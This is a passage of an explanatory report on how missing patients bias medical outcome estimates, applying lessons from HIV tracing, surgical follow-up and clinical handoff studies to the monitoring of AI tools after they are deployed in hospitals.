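The Kenyan programme lost an unusually large share of its patients. Egger and colleagues also applied the formula to 11 other African programmes, using earlier tracing studies to predict mortality among the lost patients. In the seven programmes that had lost fewer than 10% of their patients, the correction added less than 4 percentage points to estimated mortality. In the programme that had lost the most, 28.7%, it raised the estimate from just over 1% to more than 11%.

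An error that is small in percentage points can still represent a large share of the deaths. One programme had lost only 2.8% of its patients, but the correction raised its mortality estimate from 2.7% to 4.4%, so its records had probably left out more than a third of the deaths. The predictions are also uncertain. Mortality among lost patients tends to be lower in programmes that lose more of them, probably because many have switched clinics without telling the first one.

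In *Comparison of Methods for Correction of Mortality Estimates for Loss to Follow-Up*, Kiragga, Castelnuovo and colleagues (2013) checked the corrections against nearly complete data, which is rarely possible. At their clinic in Kampala, Uganda, 559 patients belonged to a research project whose staff phoned or visited anyone who missed an appointment, and the project lost only 3.5% of them. Another 5,633 patients at the clinic received routine care.

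| Estimated mortality | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Routine patients, clinic records | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| Routine patients, corrected by tracing | 11.2% | 18.5% |
| Research patients, nearly complete data | 15.6% | 19.0% |

The match after three years is less impressive than it looks because the research patients were sicker and most of them had started treatment earlier. The corrected three-year figure for routine patients fell to 11.3% when Kiragga and colleagues compared only people who had started in the same period, and rose to 21.0% when they compared only people with advanced disease. They also knew the outcomes of only 176 of the 806 routine patients lost to follow-up. The correction moved the estimate in the right direction, but a clinic could not rely on it for an exact figure.

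The search method also affects the answer. South Africa has a good national death registry, so Van Cutsem, Ford and colleagues could trace patients without visiting them (*Correcting for Mortality Among Patients Lost to Follow Up on Antiretroviral Therapy*, 2011). Of 627 people lost from a programme in Cape Town, 295 had an identity number that the researchers could look up, and 85 of those (28.8%) had died within three months of their last visit. In the raw data, which counted these deaths as dropouts, patients seemed most likely to drop out soon after starting treatment. Once the researchers removed the deaths, the risk of dropping out rose with time.

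Health records are less reliable than death registries for finding deaths among lost patients. *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy* (Nyakato, Schomaker and colleagues, 2024) used a different method to trace lost patients in each of two groups of young people with HIV. In five countries, workers searched by text message, phone and home visit, and 13.4% of the lost patients they found had died, compared with 12.6% of those still in care. In South Africa's Western Cape, researchers instead searched the province's electronic health records for lost children. Only 3.4% of the children they found had died, compared with 9.4% of those still in care. Many of the lost children had just changed clinics. The records showed appointments and prescriptions but not deaths outside health facilities, so a search of them will mostly find patients who are still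 alive.

### Patients who forgot to reply

Spine surgeons in the Nordic countries have also searched for missing patients, with more reassuring results. In *Characteristics and outcomes of patients who did not respond*, Kaur, Alhaug and colleagues (2023) followed 474 people who had surgery for a narrowed spinal canal at four Norwegian hospitals. After 12 months, 140 of them (30%) had not returned the national registry's questionnaire. The researchers contacted the 123 with usable addresses, and 64 replied, typically about four years after surgery.

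These late repliers scored an average of 28 on a 100-point disability scale, compared with 25 for people who had replied on time. Of the late repliers, 70% felt completely recovered or much improved, compared with 79% of the others. Both differences could be due to chance.

With only 64 late replies, the study could have missed a real difference. Even if the 70% is correct and applies to all 140 people who had not replied, the true success rate would be about 76% instead of 79%, which would hardly change anyone's view of the operation. A larger error is possible only if the people who never answered did much worse. Nobody knows how the 59 who ignored every message were doing, and the 17 whom the researchers could not contact included some who had died.

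An earlier Norwegian study, *Would loss to follow-up bias the outcome evaluation of patients* (Solberg, Sørlie and colleagues, 2011), was much more conclusive. It followed 633 people after lower-back surgery, and 142 (22%) did not respond after two years. The researchers reached 138 of them by phone. Among both respondents and non-respondents, 91% said the operation had helped, and pain and quality of life had improved by similar amounts. Of the non-respondents reached, 63% said they had forgotten to reply.

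Complications were more common among people who responded (6%) than among those who did not (1%). If the hospital had relied on the replies alone, it would have slightly overstated its complication rate. Solberg and colleagues caution that Norway has free health care and an up-to-date population register, so the result may not hold in other countries.

Klimko, Danner and colleagues (2024), in *Outcome measures after anterior cervical decompression and fusion surgery*, found much the same in Finland, where only 39.6% of 5,563 neck-surgery patients had answered any part of the 12-month survey. The researchers compared patients who had answered with those who had not by using national prescription records, which cover both groups. Among people who bought opioid painkillers in the year after surgery, both groups bought similar amounts. Staff at one hospital also interviewed all 60 consecutive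 patients, including 29 who had not completed the survey, and again found no difference between the groups.

Not all the Nordic studies agree. Kaur and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which people who did not respond had worse outcomes. Still, the contrast with the African studies is easy to explain, because death or severe illness stops an HIV patient from coming to the clinic, so the bad outcome itself causes the loss. A back patient can forget to post a form whether or not they have recovered.

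Not all surgery follows the Nordic pattern. *Loss to Follow-Up Matters* (Murray et al., 1997) reports on 2,268 people followed for up to 16 years after a hip replacement, 142 of whom were lost to follow-up. At their last assessment, those 142 had more pain, less movement and worse X-rays than a matched group who kept attending. The comparison covers only their condition before they were lost, but it gives good reason to suspect that more of their implants later failed.

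The study lost 6% of all patients, but that figure includes many who had not yet reached the later years of the study. The cumulative loss at 15 years was 20%. The longer a failure takes to appear, the fewer patients are left in whom anyone could see it. Murray and colleagues suggest dividing the number of patients lost by the number of known failures, and would like the result to be less than 1. In the Kenyan programme, with 3,624 dropouts and 126 deaths among those who stayed, the ratio was about 29.

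### Assuming the worst

When researchers cannot trace missing patients, they can use a worst-case analysis to estimate how bad the result might be. They assume that every missing patient had the outcome that would most damage their conclusion. For a single group, this means counting everyone missing as a failure. In a trial that compares a treatment with a control, it means assuming that every missing patient in the treatment group had the bad outcome and that no missing patient in the control group did.

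A hypothetical trial has 1,000 people in each group and loses track of 20 in each. Among the rest, it records 50 heart attacks in the treatment group and 75 in the control group. In the worst case, all the missing treated patients had heart attacks and none of the missing controls did. The totals become 70 and 75, and the apparent benefit almost disappears, although only 2% of the participants are missing. Under a milder assumption, missing treated patients had heart attacks at three times the rate of other treated patients, while missing controls had them at the same rate as other controls. The totals are then roughly 53 and 77, and the benefit remains.

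In *Bias and Loss to Follow‐Up in Cardiovascular Randomized Trials*, Fong, Ford and colleagues (2020) did this kind of calculation for real trials. They reviewed 117 trials from eight leading journals, all with statistically significant results, meaning chance alone would rarely produce a difference so large. Of these, 91 reported losing participants, with a median loss of 2%. The table shows how many of the 91 would no longer have a significant result.

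| Assumption about the missing participants | Trials that lose significance |
|---|---|
| Treatment group: same rate as those followed; controls: 1.5 times the rate | 2% |
| Treatment group: 3 times the rate; controls: same rate | 16% |
| Nobody had the bad outcome | 4% |
| Everyone had the bad outcome | 11% |
| Only those in the control group had it (best case) | 3% |
| Only those in the treatment group had it (worst case) | 33% |

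Fong and colleagues consider the first two assumptions more plausible. Under those, most of the trials' results hold, but up to one in six does not. The trial reports contained little to help readers judge which assumption was closest to the truth. None compared the missing participants' characteristics at the start with those of the other participants, and only six discussed how the losses might affect the result.

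A worst-case analysis is most useful when the conclusion still holds in the worst case. When many patients are missing, the range of possible results is often too wide to be of much use. In the Kenyan programme, overall mortality could have been anywhere from about 3%, if all 3,003 dropouts who were not found were alive, to 36%, if all of them were dead.

Counting missing patients as failures can also make a treatment look much worse than it is. In *Impact of active patient follow-up on worst-case implant survival analysis*, Matharu, McBryde and colleagues counted patients this way until they found them, and recalculated the results of a type of hip surgery every month as they searched. The estimated share of implants that lasted ten years rose as they found more patients, and was 96.3% once nobody was missing.

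### When patients who attend check-ups have more failures

The worry so far has been that missing patients do worse than the records suggest, but a large English study seems to show the opposite. *Association between outpatient follow-up and incidence of revision* (Pinedo-Villanueva, Kolovos and colleagues, 2023) used health records to follow 9,856 people with a knee replacement and 10,837 with a hip replacement. Guidelines recommended long-term check-ups for everyone, but fewer than half had visited an orthopaedic department between five and ten years after surgery.

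The researchers compared how often patients later had a revision, an operation to repair or replace the implant. For knees, the rate was 3.6% among patients with a follow-up visit and 0.6% among those without. For hips, it was 3.2% and 1.4%. After the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and a few other characteristics, patients with a visit were still more than five times as likely to have a knee revision and about twice as likely to have a hip revision.

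One reading is that examinations find failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. An implant can loosen without causing pain, and a surgeon who examines the patient may discover this in time to operate. Patients who stay away may have just as many loose implants, but the records list them as successes because nobody has examined them.

A second reading is that patients with problems are the ones who attend. Pinedo-Villanueva and colleagues think a likely explanation is that surgeons keep seeing people whose implants they expect to fail and discharge the rest. The researchers also did not know the reason for any visit, so a patient who went because a knee had started to hurt could count as followed up. Regular check-ups may also lead surgeons to do some operations that patients do not need.

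These readings have opposite implications for a hospital that wants to save money on check-ups. If check-ups find hidden failures, stopping them would lower the revision rate while more patients lived with failing implants. If surgeons already know whom to watch, the hospital could safely discharge the others. The revision rates are consistent with both readings, so to tell them apart, somebody would have to examine a sample of the patients who never came back or assign check-ups at random.

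### Why a sample is enough

Missing patients may therefore be worse off than the rest, as in Kenya, or much the same, as in Norway, and a clinic cannot tell which from the proportion missing. It may overlook most of its failures if it assumes these patients are fine, or give up a treatment that works if it counts them all as failures.

Researchers can correct a mortality estimate by tracing a sample of the patients lost to follow-up. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment among active patients*, a 2018 survey of Zambian HIV clinics, tried to trace 2,892 of 28,111 lost patients and learned whether 2,163 of them were alive. Those findings raised the estimate of two-year mortality among new patients from 2.1% to 8.3%.

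A much smaller search can be informative if the researchers choose the sample at random and find nearly everyone in it. Suppose the Kenyan programme had picked 100 dropouts at random, found them all and learned that 20 had died. Mortality among all the dropouts would then very probably lie between 13% and 29%, which puts overall mortality between about 6% and 13%. That range is wide, but even its low end is far above the recorded 1.7%. Looking hard for 100 people is better than looking briefly for 1,000, because a brief search finds the people who are easiest to reach, who may not be typical.

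Somebody has to prepare for such a search before anyone goes missing. The Kenyan outreach workers relied on cards staff had filled in at enrolment, and the Nordic researchers had national registers. The duty to look therefore suits whoever can keep a way to reach people after they leave. That also applies when an AI system's customers go silent.

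## Who watches AI systems after release

Many hospitals have nobody whose job is to look for failures in their AI systems, whereas the Kenyan HIV programme employed outreach workers to find patients who had stopped coming. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Kellie Owens, Zachary Griffen and Lasya Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts about what happens to a model once it is in use. Ten were clinical informaticists, who manage a hospital's clinical data and software. The others were computer scientists, clinicians and specialists in law or ethics. Most interviewees could describe a model that had failed, and in nearly all of those cases somebody had found the problem by chance or in a one-off check.

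One computer scientist had worked in the IT department of a medical institution whose laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. Nobody noticed until a researcher complained that the data made no sense. Owens and colleagues do not say that this system used AI, so the story is evidence about hospital software in general. A wrong AI score could be even harder to catch. A doctor may be able to tell from the patient's condition that a blood result is wrong, but a triage score that is too low looks the same as a correct score for someone who is not very ill.

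Monitoring, where it existed, tended to be irregular. The chief informatics officer of a large academic hospital said that staff had monitored nothing about five years earlier, but later decided to check each model at least once a year. A physician at another academic centre said that staff checked a tool's performance against the published figures at some later date. Many organisations had dashboards that tracked accuracy, usually with separate results by race and gender. Such a dashboard could easily miss the interpreter fault because it does not separate patients by language. Owens and colleagues found no well-funded, structured maintenance plan anywhere, even at large academic hospitals that were building their own models.

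### Whose job it is

Interviewees tended to say that someone else should do this work. A computer scientist who builds models doubted that researchers should have to make sure a deployment goes well and suggested the hospital's IT team, but then withdrew the suggestion because IT teams already struggle with old software. Another computer scientist agreed that IT staff were too busy "keeping the lights on". That often leaves the work to clinicians, which a legal expert compared to sending a whole football team off the pitch except the goalkeeper. The first computer scientist concluded that no existing job was a natural fit and that hospitals might need to create one with decent pay.

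Ganesh and colleagues interviewed staff from radiology departments in the US and UK. A British clinical scientist saw little point in planning how to monitor AI tools until people agreed who was responsible for it. Some interviewees wanted individual departments to be responsible, while others favoured a central body or an independent outsider. One American radiologist's hospital lacked the resources to check its tools and trusted the vendors to report on them. Elsewhere, medical students and trainee doctors did some of the governance work, often as volunteers.

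In a 2024 survey of US hospitals, 74% of those using predictive AI said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating it. This could be a sensible precaution, like a bank having separate risk managers and auditors, or it could be the vacuum that Owens and colleagues describe, depending on whether each group has its own task. The survey did not establish whether they do. The American Medical Association has since published a brief that assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations, as Vaidya reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026).

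### Strategic ignorance

Owens and colleagues think some of this neglect benefits the institutions. They borrow the term "strategic ignorance" from the sociologist Linsey McGoey, who uses it for ignorance that people maintain because it protects their power, profits or freedom from blame. In an earlier essay for the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, Owens gave the example of institutions that deny liability for a tool's harm by claiming they could not have known about it (The Hastings Center's *For Ethical Use of AI in Medicine, Don’t Overlook Maintenance and Repair*).

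In the triage case, a hospital that compared its results by language every month might have to explain in court why nobody acted on the report from month two, which would not exist if the hospital had never made the comparison.

The interviews are good evidence that people in hospitals know about these risks but put other things first. Nearly all participants talked about drift or bias. One informaticist said that people know the problems very well, but then add, "I don't want to be left behind." That worry is about competitors, though, and it would lead a hospital to skip monitoring even if nobody there had thought about a lawsuit.

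The labor that audits require could have the same effect. Stanford's hospital system took eight to ten months and 115 hours of work to audit two models for fairness and reliability, according to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*. Robert Califf, who then headed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said he did not believe any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.

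These explanations call for different remedies. If hospitals avoid monitoring because they fear liability, a law under which ignorance is no excuse should help. It would do little for a hospital that cannot afford monitoring, though it might lead the hospital to stop using the tool.

Owens and colleagues acknowledge that their study is small and relies on what people chose to say about their own institutions. The interviewers found participants through personal contacts, academic websites and referrals from other participants. All the participants did some academic research, so their hospitals may well monitor AI better than most. But people with a story about a failed model may have been keener to talk.

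Stanford has since built the kind of monitoring system the interviewers could not find. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework now in use there, which tracks whether each AI system is running properly, is still accurate and still benefits patients and staff. Each system's plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if a figure changes and what they must do. For the triage tool, a hospital could require the head of the emergency department to review missed cases by language every month and suspend the tool for any language group whose miss rate doubled. Keyes and colleagues warn that the effort and cost will be a problem for hospitals with fewer resources.

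### What the hospital surveys found

National surveys give a better idea of how common monitoring is. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which uses the newest survey, reports that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025. The share using generative AI, which produces text and other material, was 77%, more than double the 2024 figure. Its most common use was to listen to consultations and write up the notes. The study did not measure monitoring, but the 2024 round of the survey has figures on it.

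In that round, hospitals reported how many of their predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of getting worse, they had evaluated on their own data. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that, among hospitals that used such models, 65.6% had checked most or all of them for accuracy and 52.9% for bias. After deployment, 53.3% monitored most or all of their models, and 32.6% did none of these things for most of their models. The 2023 figures were 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, so checking seems to have become somewhat more common, especially for bias.

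These percentages probably make hospitals look more careful than they are. Only about half of the invited hospitals took part in 2024. Everson and colleagues adjusted for differences such as size and location, but they could not adjust for how careful a hospital was. One person answered for each hospital, and at 18% of hospitals using predictive AI, that person did not know whether anyone evaluated or monitored it after deployment. The survey also did not cover how good the monitoring was, so a hospital that only checks one overall accuracy figure each year could truthfully say that it monitors its models.

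The most thorough hospitals were also not the first to adopt generative AI. By 2024, 40% of the hospitals that did all three kinds of check for most of their predictive models were using it, compared with 61% of those that did only one. Among hospitals that did none, 28% were using it, but many of those hospitals had no plans to use it soon. Everson and colleagues see evidence that some hospitals are adopting these tools without complete safeguards.

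Official advice to monitor AI systems after release is already common. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a 2026 review, found that 16 of 19 governance frameworks call for maintenance and monitoring.

### A sepsis score and a mortality score

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model at their own hospital, where it had missed two-thirds of sepsis patients. They compared the model's alerts with patients' diagnoses, which any of the hundreds of hospitals using it could in principle have done. Others may have done the same without publishing.

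That test is now five years old and covered the version in use at the time. Later work suggests that other products had the same problem. Owens and colleagues cite a 2022 investigation by the news site STAT, which suggested that models for predicting sepsis can become no better than chance after a few years. More recently, researchers at Yale compared six systems that warn staff when a patient is about to get much worse, and found that they differed greatly. Scientific American reports that a supercomputer took several days to run the data. Few hospitals could run such a comparison before choosing a product.

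The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses an algorithm that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die and reminds their doctors to discuss what treatment they want towards the end of life. In a routine check, the health system found that during the COVID-19 pandemic the algorithm had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die. Ravi Parikh, whose 2022 study reported the decline, said the algorithm had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that might have spared a patient unnecessary chemotherapy.

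Checking was easier at Penn because death is easy to count and the hospital had an earlier level of accuracy to compare with. For a triage tool, a clinician has to spend time judging whether each patient should have seen a doctor sooner. Even at Penn, the check came after conversations had already been missed and could only limit how long this went on, so its value depends on how often somebody repeats it. At 4 extra missed patients a month, the interpreter fault could affect 48 people between annual checks.

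### Monitoring a rented language model

Penn's algorithm does one job, whereas a hospital may use the same language model for many. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2026) argues that hospitals should therefore monitor the model across all its uses. In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write up consultations and prepare instructions for patients going home. In each task, the model occasionally leaves out important information, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. By examining the errors from all three tasks together, the hospital finds that they occur when the model receives too much text at once. It can then fix the problem in all three by shortening the input.

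Kellogg and colleagues do not report a trial of this proposal. The method would also not suit every fault. For example, if the triage tool mishandles short notes because of where the software firm set the cut-off, the fault would not appear in the model's other tasks.

Kellogg and colleagues point out that a hospital that rents a model may not know when the supplier changes it. The hospital could check by keeping a few hundred old triage notes and rescoring them every week. If the average score suddenly moved, something in the software had probably changed. The hospital would need to compare averages because a language model can give different answers to the same question, as a team at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, found when it tested a tool for finding research on genetic variants. To judge whether the new scores were better or worse, the hospital would also need to know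 what had happened to the patients.

### What AI companies can see

A company that runs a model on its own servers processes every request and answer. It can count them and, if its terms allow, scan them for problems. A company like OpenAI can use such scans to estimate how many of its users show signs of psychosis or mania. This works best when the evidence of harm is in the conversation. In the triage case, the model company would receive a nurse's note and send back an answer, but would learn nothing more about the patient.

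Privacy rules can further limit what the company sees. A hospital may refuse to let the company keep or read its patients' notes, and patients would probably want it to refuse. But then the company has no old requests to examine when someone reports a fault seven months later. The hospital could instead keep the notes and scores itself and send the companies only totals, such as how many patients in each language group the tool missed. The software firm could add up these totals across its customers without seeing any patient's name.

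If the hospital downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, the company that published the model sees none of this use. This way, nobody can change the model without the hospital's knowledge. But the hospital also becomes the only party able to monitor the model in use, which is a poor arrangement for a small hospital with few cases and no data scientist.

A company may also choose what to publish about harm. OpenAI's estimate at least gives the number of people affected relative to the number of users. A count of complaints alone would be much less useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool. Ten complaints could mean that ten of 1,000 customers had a problem, or that only ten had looked for one. To tell which, the hospital would need to know how many customers the company had asked, how many had answered, and whether anyone had checked on the rest.

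### Estimating failures among silent customers

The correction researchers use for HIV clinics can also be applied to customers. In a hypothetical case, a software firm sells a triage tool to 1,000 hospitals. After a year, 600 have sent in reports, 18 of which (3%) describe a serious failure. The other 400 have sent nothing. If the firm publishes the 3% figure, it assumes the silent hospitals are doing as well as the others.

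To test this, the firm picks 40 of the 400 at random, visits all of them and finds a serious failure at 8 (20%). The estimate for all 1,000 customers is then:

*(0.6 × 3%) + (0.4 × 20%) = 1.8% + 8% = 9.8%*

That is about 98 hospitals with a serious failure, and the firm had heard from 18 of them. Because the sample is small, the true rate among the silent hospitals could plausibly be between about 10.5% and 35%. That puts the overall rate between roughly 6% and 16%, at least twice the figure in the reports.

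The result depends on reaching nearly everyone in the sample. Suppose that 10 of the 40 hospitals refuse a visit and the firm finds failures at 6 of the other 30. The failure rate among silent customers is then 15% if none of the 10 has a failure and 40% if all of them do, so the overall estimate could be anything from 7.8% to 17.8%, before allowing for chance. A hospital that refuses may be busy, or its lawyers may have advised it to say nothing.

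Customers can also go silent for harmless reasons, such as having stopped using the tool or being satisfied with it. In that case the firm might find a failure at only 1 of the 40, and the overall estimate would be 2.8%, slightly below the reported figure. As with the Norwegian back patients who forgot their questionnaires, the firm cannot tell from the number of missing replies which explanation is right.

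AI systems present a difficulty that the HIV researchers did not have. Relatives know whether a patient has died, but a hospital may not know that its triage tool is faulty. Phoning the silent hospitals would therefore not be enough. Somebody would have to check their records, along with those of a sample of the 600 hospitals that reported, since some of those may also have unnoticed faults. Otherwise the silent hospitals might look worse only because the firm had examined them more closely.

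Making 40 visits would be manageable. At the pace of Stanford's audit, about 58 hours per model, they would take some 2,300 hours, a little more than one person's working year. Examining all 400 silent hospitals would take one person more than ten years.

### Who has a reason not to look

Only the software firm has the full list of customers, so it is best placed to draw the sample. This supports the view that developers should own late failures, at least to the extent of having to look for them. But in the example, sampling raised the count from 18 known failures to an estimated 98, and each additional failure could lead to a claim, which gives the firm a reason not to look. The EU's new liability rules weaken that reason but do not remove it, because a patient who never learns about the fault will not sue.

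Hospitals have the records that show what happened to patients, so half-hearted monitoring is a more serious lapse for them than for a firm that cannot see those records. Some of the people Ganesh and colleagues interviewed said that worries about liability and reputation discourage hospitals from sharing results with one another. One hospital may then find the interpreter fault, fix it locally and tell nobody, while 99 others keep using the faulty tool.

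Nurses and doctors can be the first to notice that a tool is failing. An informaticist told Owens and colleagues that several nurses might each see a tool fail one patient of the same kind, months apart, and each think it was a one-off. Somebody has to collect these observations. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, now accepts reports about AI through its network for reporting medical device problems, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). But a nurse who reports a bad score may have accepted that score herself, so she needs some assurance that the report will not be used against her.

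Under shared ownership, the firm could select the sample and the hospitals could give the checker access to their records. An outside checker would have less to lose from a bad result than the firm or the hospitals. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said in November 2026 that the FDA had contracted ECRI to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use and that it was looking for hospitals to take part, but he gave no timetable. US oversight of hospital AI is split among several agencies, and none follows a system from approval through its whole working life, as Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*.

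Schabacker also wants hospitals to settle in advance who can override a device, who can suspend it across a unit and who decides when it is safe to use again. Naming someone in a plan helps only while that person still works there and understands the system. One informaticist told Owens and colleagues that the hardest part was keeping people. The hospital cannot afford senior engineers, so it hires junior ones and trains them until they know its models well, and then they leave for better-paid jobs.

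## Whether a handoff transfers responsibility or loses it

When an engineer leaves, somebody else has to learn how the hospital's models behave and take over monitoring them. Go-live also requires a project team to transfer both knowledge and responsibility to a department, and one transfer can happen without the other. The project team can give the head of the emergency department a thick manual without anybody agreeing who will check the triage scores by language. Or she can agree to be responsible for the tool without learning that its makers never tested it on people who speak through an interpreter.

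*Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* counts both transfers as part of a medical handoff. According to the paper, the start of the night shift is especially risky because the night doctor has more patients, does not know most of them and gets less help from senior colleagues. An emergency department is in a similar position with an AI tool after the project team leaves.

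### The I-PASS method

I-PASS is a method for handing over patients that Amy Starmer, a paediatrician in Boston, developed with colleagues. Its name stands for five parts:

- Illness severity: whether the patient is stable, unstable or a "watcher" who might get worse.
- Patient summary: why the patient came in, what has happened since and what the plan is.
- Action list: the tasks that remain, or a statement that there are none.
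- Situation awareness and contingency plans: what might go wrong and what to do if it does.
- Synthesis by receiver: the person taking over repeats the main points back.

A doctor can deliver the first four parts while the receiving doctor is thinking about something else. The fifth shows whether the receiver took in the information, and lets them ask questions or point out that a task belongs to somebody else. Repeating a task, however, is not quite the same as accepting it. A night doctor can correctly repeat that a patient needs a blood test at midnight but still assume that the day team has arranged it.

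*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) tested the I-PASS handoff method with trainee doctors at nine children's units in the US and Canada. Researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the method, and then counted again over the same months a year later. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events (injuries caused by errors) fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions.

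A before-and-after study like this cannot rule out that something else improved over the same period. I-PASS is still the most likely explanation, because injuries not caused by an error hardly changed (from 3.0 to 2.8 per 100 admissions). The physicians who classified each incident also did not know which period it came from, although the nurses who searched for incidents did.

Receivers repeated information back more often at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one of the others, the error rate rose from 22.1 to 26.0, although that could be due to chance. At the hospital that improved most, the rate fell from 54.0 to 29.8. Without that hospital, the overall reduction would have been about 17%.

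The doctors also had a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play, and feedback from senior colleagues who watched them, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from repeating back. Spoken handoffs took only slightly longer, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4 before.

### Better handoffs without better outcomes

Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, adapted the I-PASS handoff method for two US trauma centres. They checked 705 written handoffs for nine elements, such as the patient's history and the plan for antibiotics. Eight of the nine had improved significantly 18 months later. But they found no significant difference in readmissions, infections, blood clots or delirium between 1,012 patients from before the change and 972 from after it.

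The study may have been too small to find a difference, and readmissions depend on much besides handoffs. It also measured what the sender wrote, and none of the nine elements covered whether the receiver repeated anything back. Documents can therefore improve without evidence that their recipients understand more or know which tasks are theirs. In safety reports from before the change, confusion about who was responsible for a patient came up more often than missing information (22% versus 17%).

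A new handoff method can also fade after its launch. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes a written tool that staff at an Atlanta hospital used only 45% of the time and stopped using when the project ended, even though it was still in the records system. In interviews, some said they had filled it in but suspected that the night staff never read it. Many preferred the hospital's chat function, partly because the other person could reply. The trauma centres kept their method going with reminders, training for every new group of doctors and polite emails to people who did not use it. A hospital that wants proper handoffs for its AI tools probably needs somebody to do the same.

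### Whether changing anaesthetists harms patients

These studies compare better handoffs with worse ones, but do not show whether patients would be safer with no handoff. Anaesthetists have studied that question because one sometimes takes over from another during an operation.

A study in Ontario, Canada, covered 313,066 adults who had major surgery between 2009 and 2015. In 5,941 of the operations, a second anaesthetist took over completely. Of those patients, 44% died, returned to hospital or had a major complication within 30 days, compared with 29% of patients who had the same anaesthetist throughout.

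Much of that gap comes from confounding. Long, urgent operations are more dangerous and also more likely to run past the end of somebody's shift. Operations with a handover lasted 321 minutes on average, compared with 199 for the others, and 42% of them were urgent, compared with 27%.

Suppose 20% of short operations and 50% of long ones end badly, whoever gives the anaesthetic. If 200 of 300 operations with a handover are long, 40% of the 300 will end badly. If 50 of 300 operations without a handover are long, 25% will end badly. Handovers would look harmful even though they had no effect.

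The Ontario researchers adjusted for the length and type of surgery, other illnesses and several more factors, which cut the difference from 14.1 percentage points to 6.8. They could adjust only for what the province's records contained, and those records did not show, for example, how experienced the replacement anaesthetist was.

Random assignment deals with this problem by making the two groups similar except for the handover and chance differences. HandiCAP, a trial at 12 German centres, randomly assigned 1,817 seriously ill patients to have a complete handover during surgery or none. Bad outcomes followed 30% of the operations with a handover and 33% of those without one.

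| Comparison | With handover | Without handover | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario, before adjustment | 44% | 29% | 14.1 (12.8 to 15.3) |
| Ontario, after adjustment | 36% | 29% | 6.8 (4.5 to 9.1) |
| HandiCAP | 30% | 33% | −2.5 (−6.8 to 1.9) |

The trial was much smaller than the Ontario study, but its size does not explain why the results disagree. The trial's results are compatible with handovers raising the risk by up to about 2 points, whereas the lowest plausible increase from Ontario is 4.5. Either the Ontario adjustment missed something important, or handovers were safer in the trial than in Ontario.

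A handoff can either transfer responsibility or lose it. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials, a website on research methods, the HandiCAP trial of anaesthesia handovers left out operations at night and at weekends, when tired staff may make handovers riskier. The results may also not apply in other health systems. ESAIC, a European society for anaesthesia and intensive care, reports that the supervising anaesthetist knew whether a patient was in the trial, but the anaesthetist in the room did not. None of the hospitals used a standard handover protocol, so the trial tested ordinary daytime handovers and cannot show whether a method like I-PASS would improve them.

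Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, combined 14 studies and estimated that handovers are associated with a 44% higher risk of death or complications. But 13 of the 14 used existing records, as the Ontario study did, and combining studies does not remove a bias they share. The review also mislabels the Ontario study as single-centre. One of its larger US studies found no significant link between handovers and harm, and slightly fewer bad outcomes when an anaesthetist took a break and came back. By contrast, *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality* found more deaths after handovers at both 30 days and one year among 102,156 heart-surgery patients in Ontario. HandiCAP is the better guide to planned daytime handovers, but the question remains open for nights and weekends.

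The trial suggests that handing over a patient does not have to cause harm. But an operating theatre is unusually well suited to a handoff. The replacement is a qualified anaesthetist who stands beside the patient, everybody in the room can see who is now in charge, and the surgeon usually stays. When a project team hands a triage tool to an emergency department, everyone who understood the tool may leave, and the department may have nobody with the same training.

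### When two people get the warning

Responsibility is easier to lose when a message goes to several people in different places. Singh, Thomas and colleagues studied this at a veterans' hospital in Houston and its clinics (*Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, 2009). When a scan showed something critical, the radiologist sent an electronic alert to whoever had ordered the scan. If that person was a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in, the patient's primary care practitioner also got the alert.

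Of 1,196 alerts, 92 (7.7%) had led to no action after four weeks. Most of the 92 concerned a possible new cancer, and 11 of the patients turned out to have one. Clinicians had opened most of the neglected alerts. They failed to act on 7.3% of opened alerts and 9.7% of unopened ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Alerts sent to two people were more likely to go without timely follow-up than alerts sent to one, with an odds ratio of 1.99. Because missed follow-up was uncommon, that means roughly twice the risk. If two people each overlooked one alert in 13, independently of each other, both would overlook fewer than one in 100, so a second recipient ought to have made neglect much rarer.

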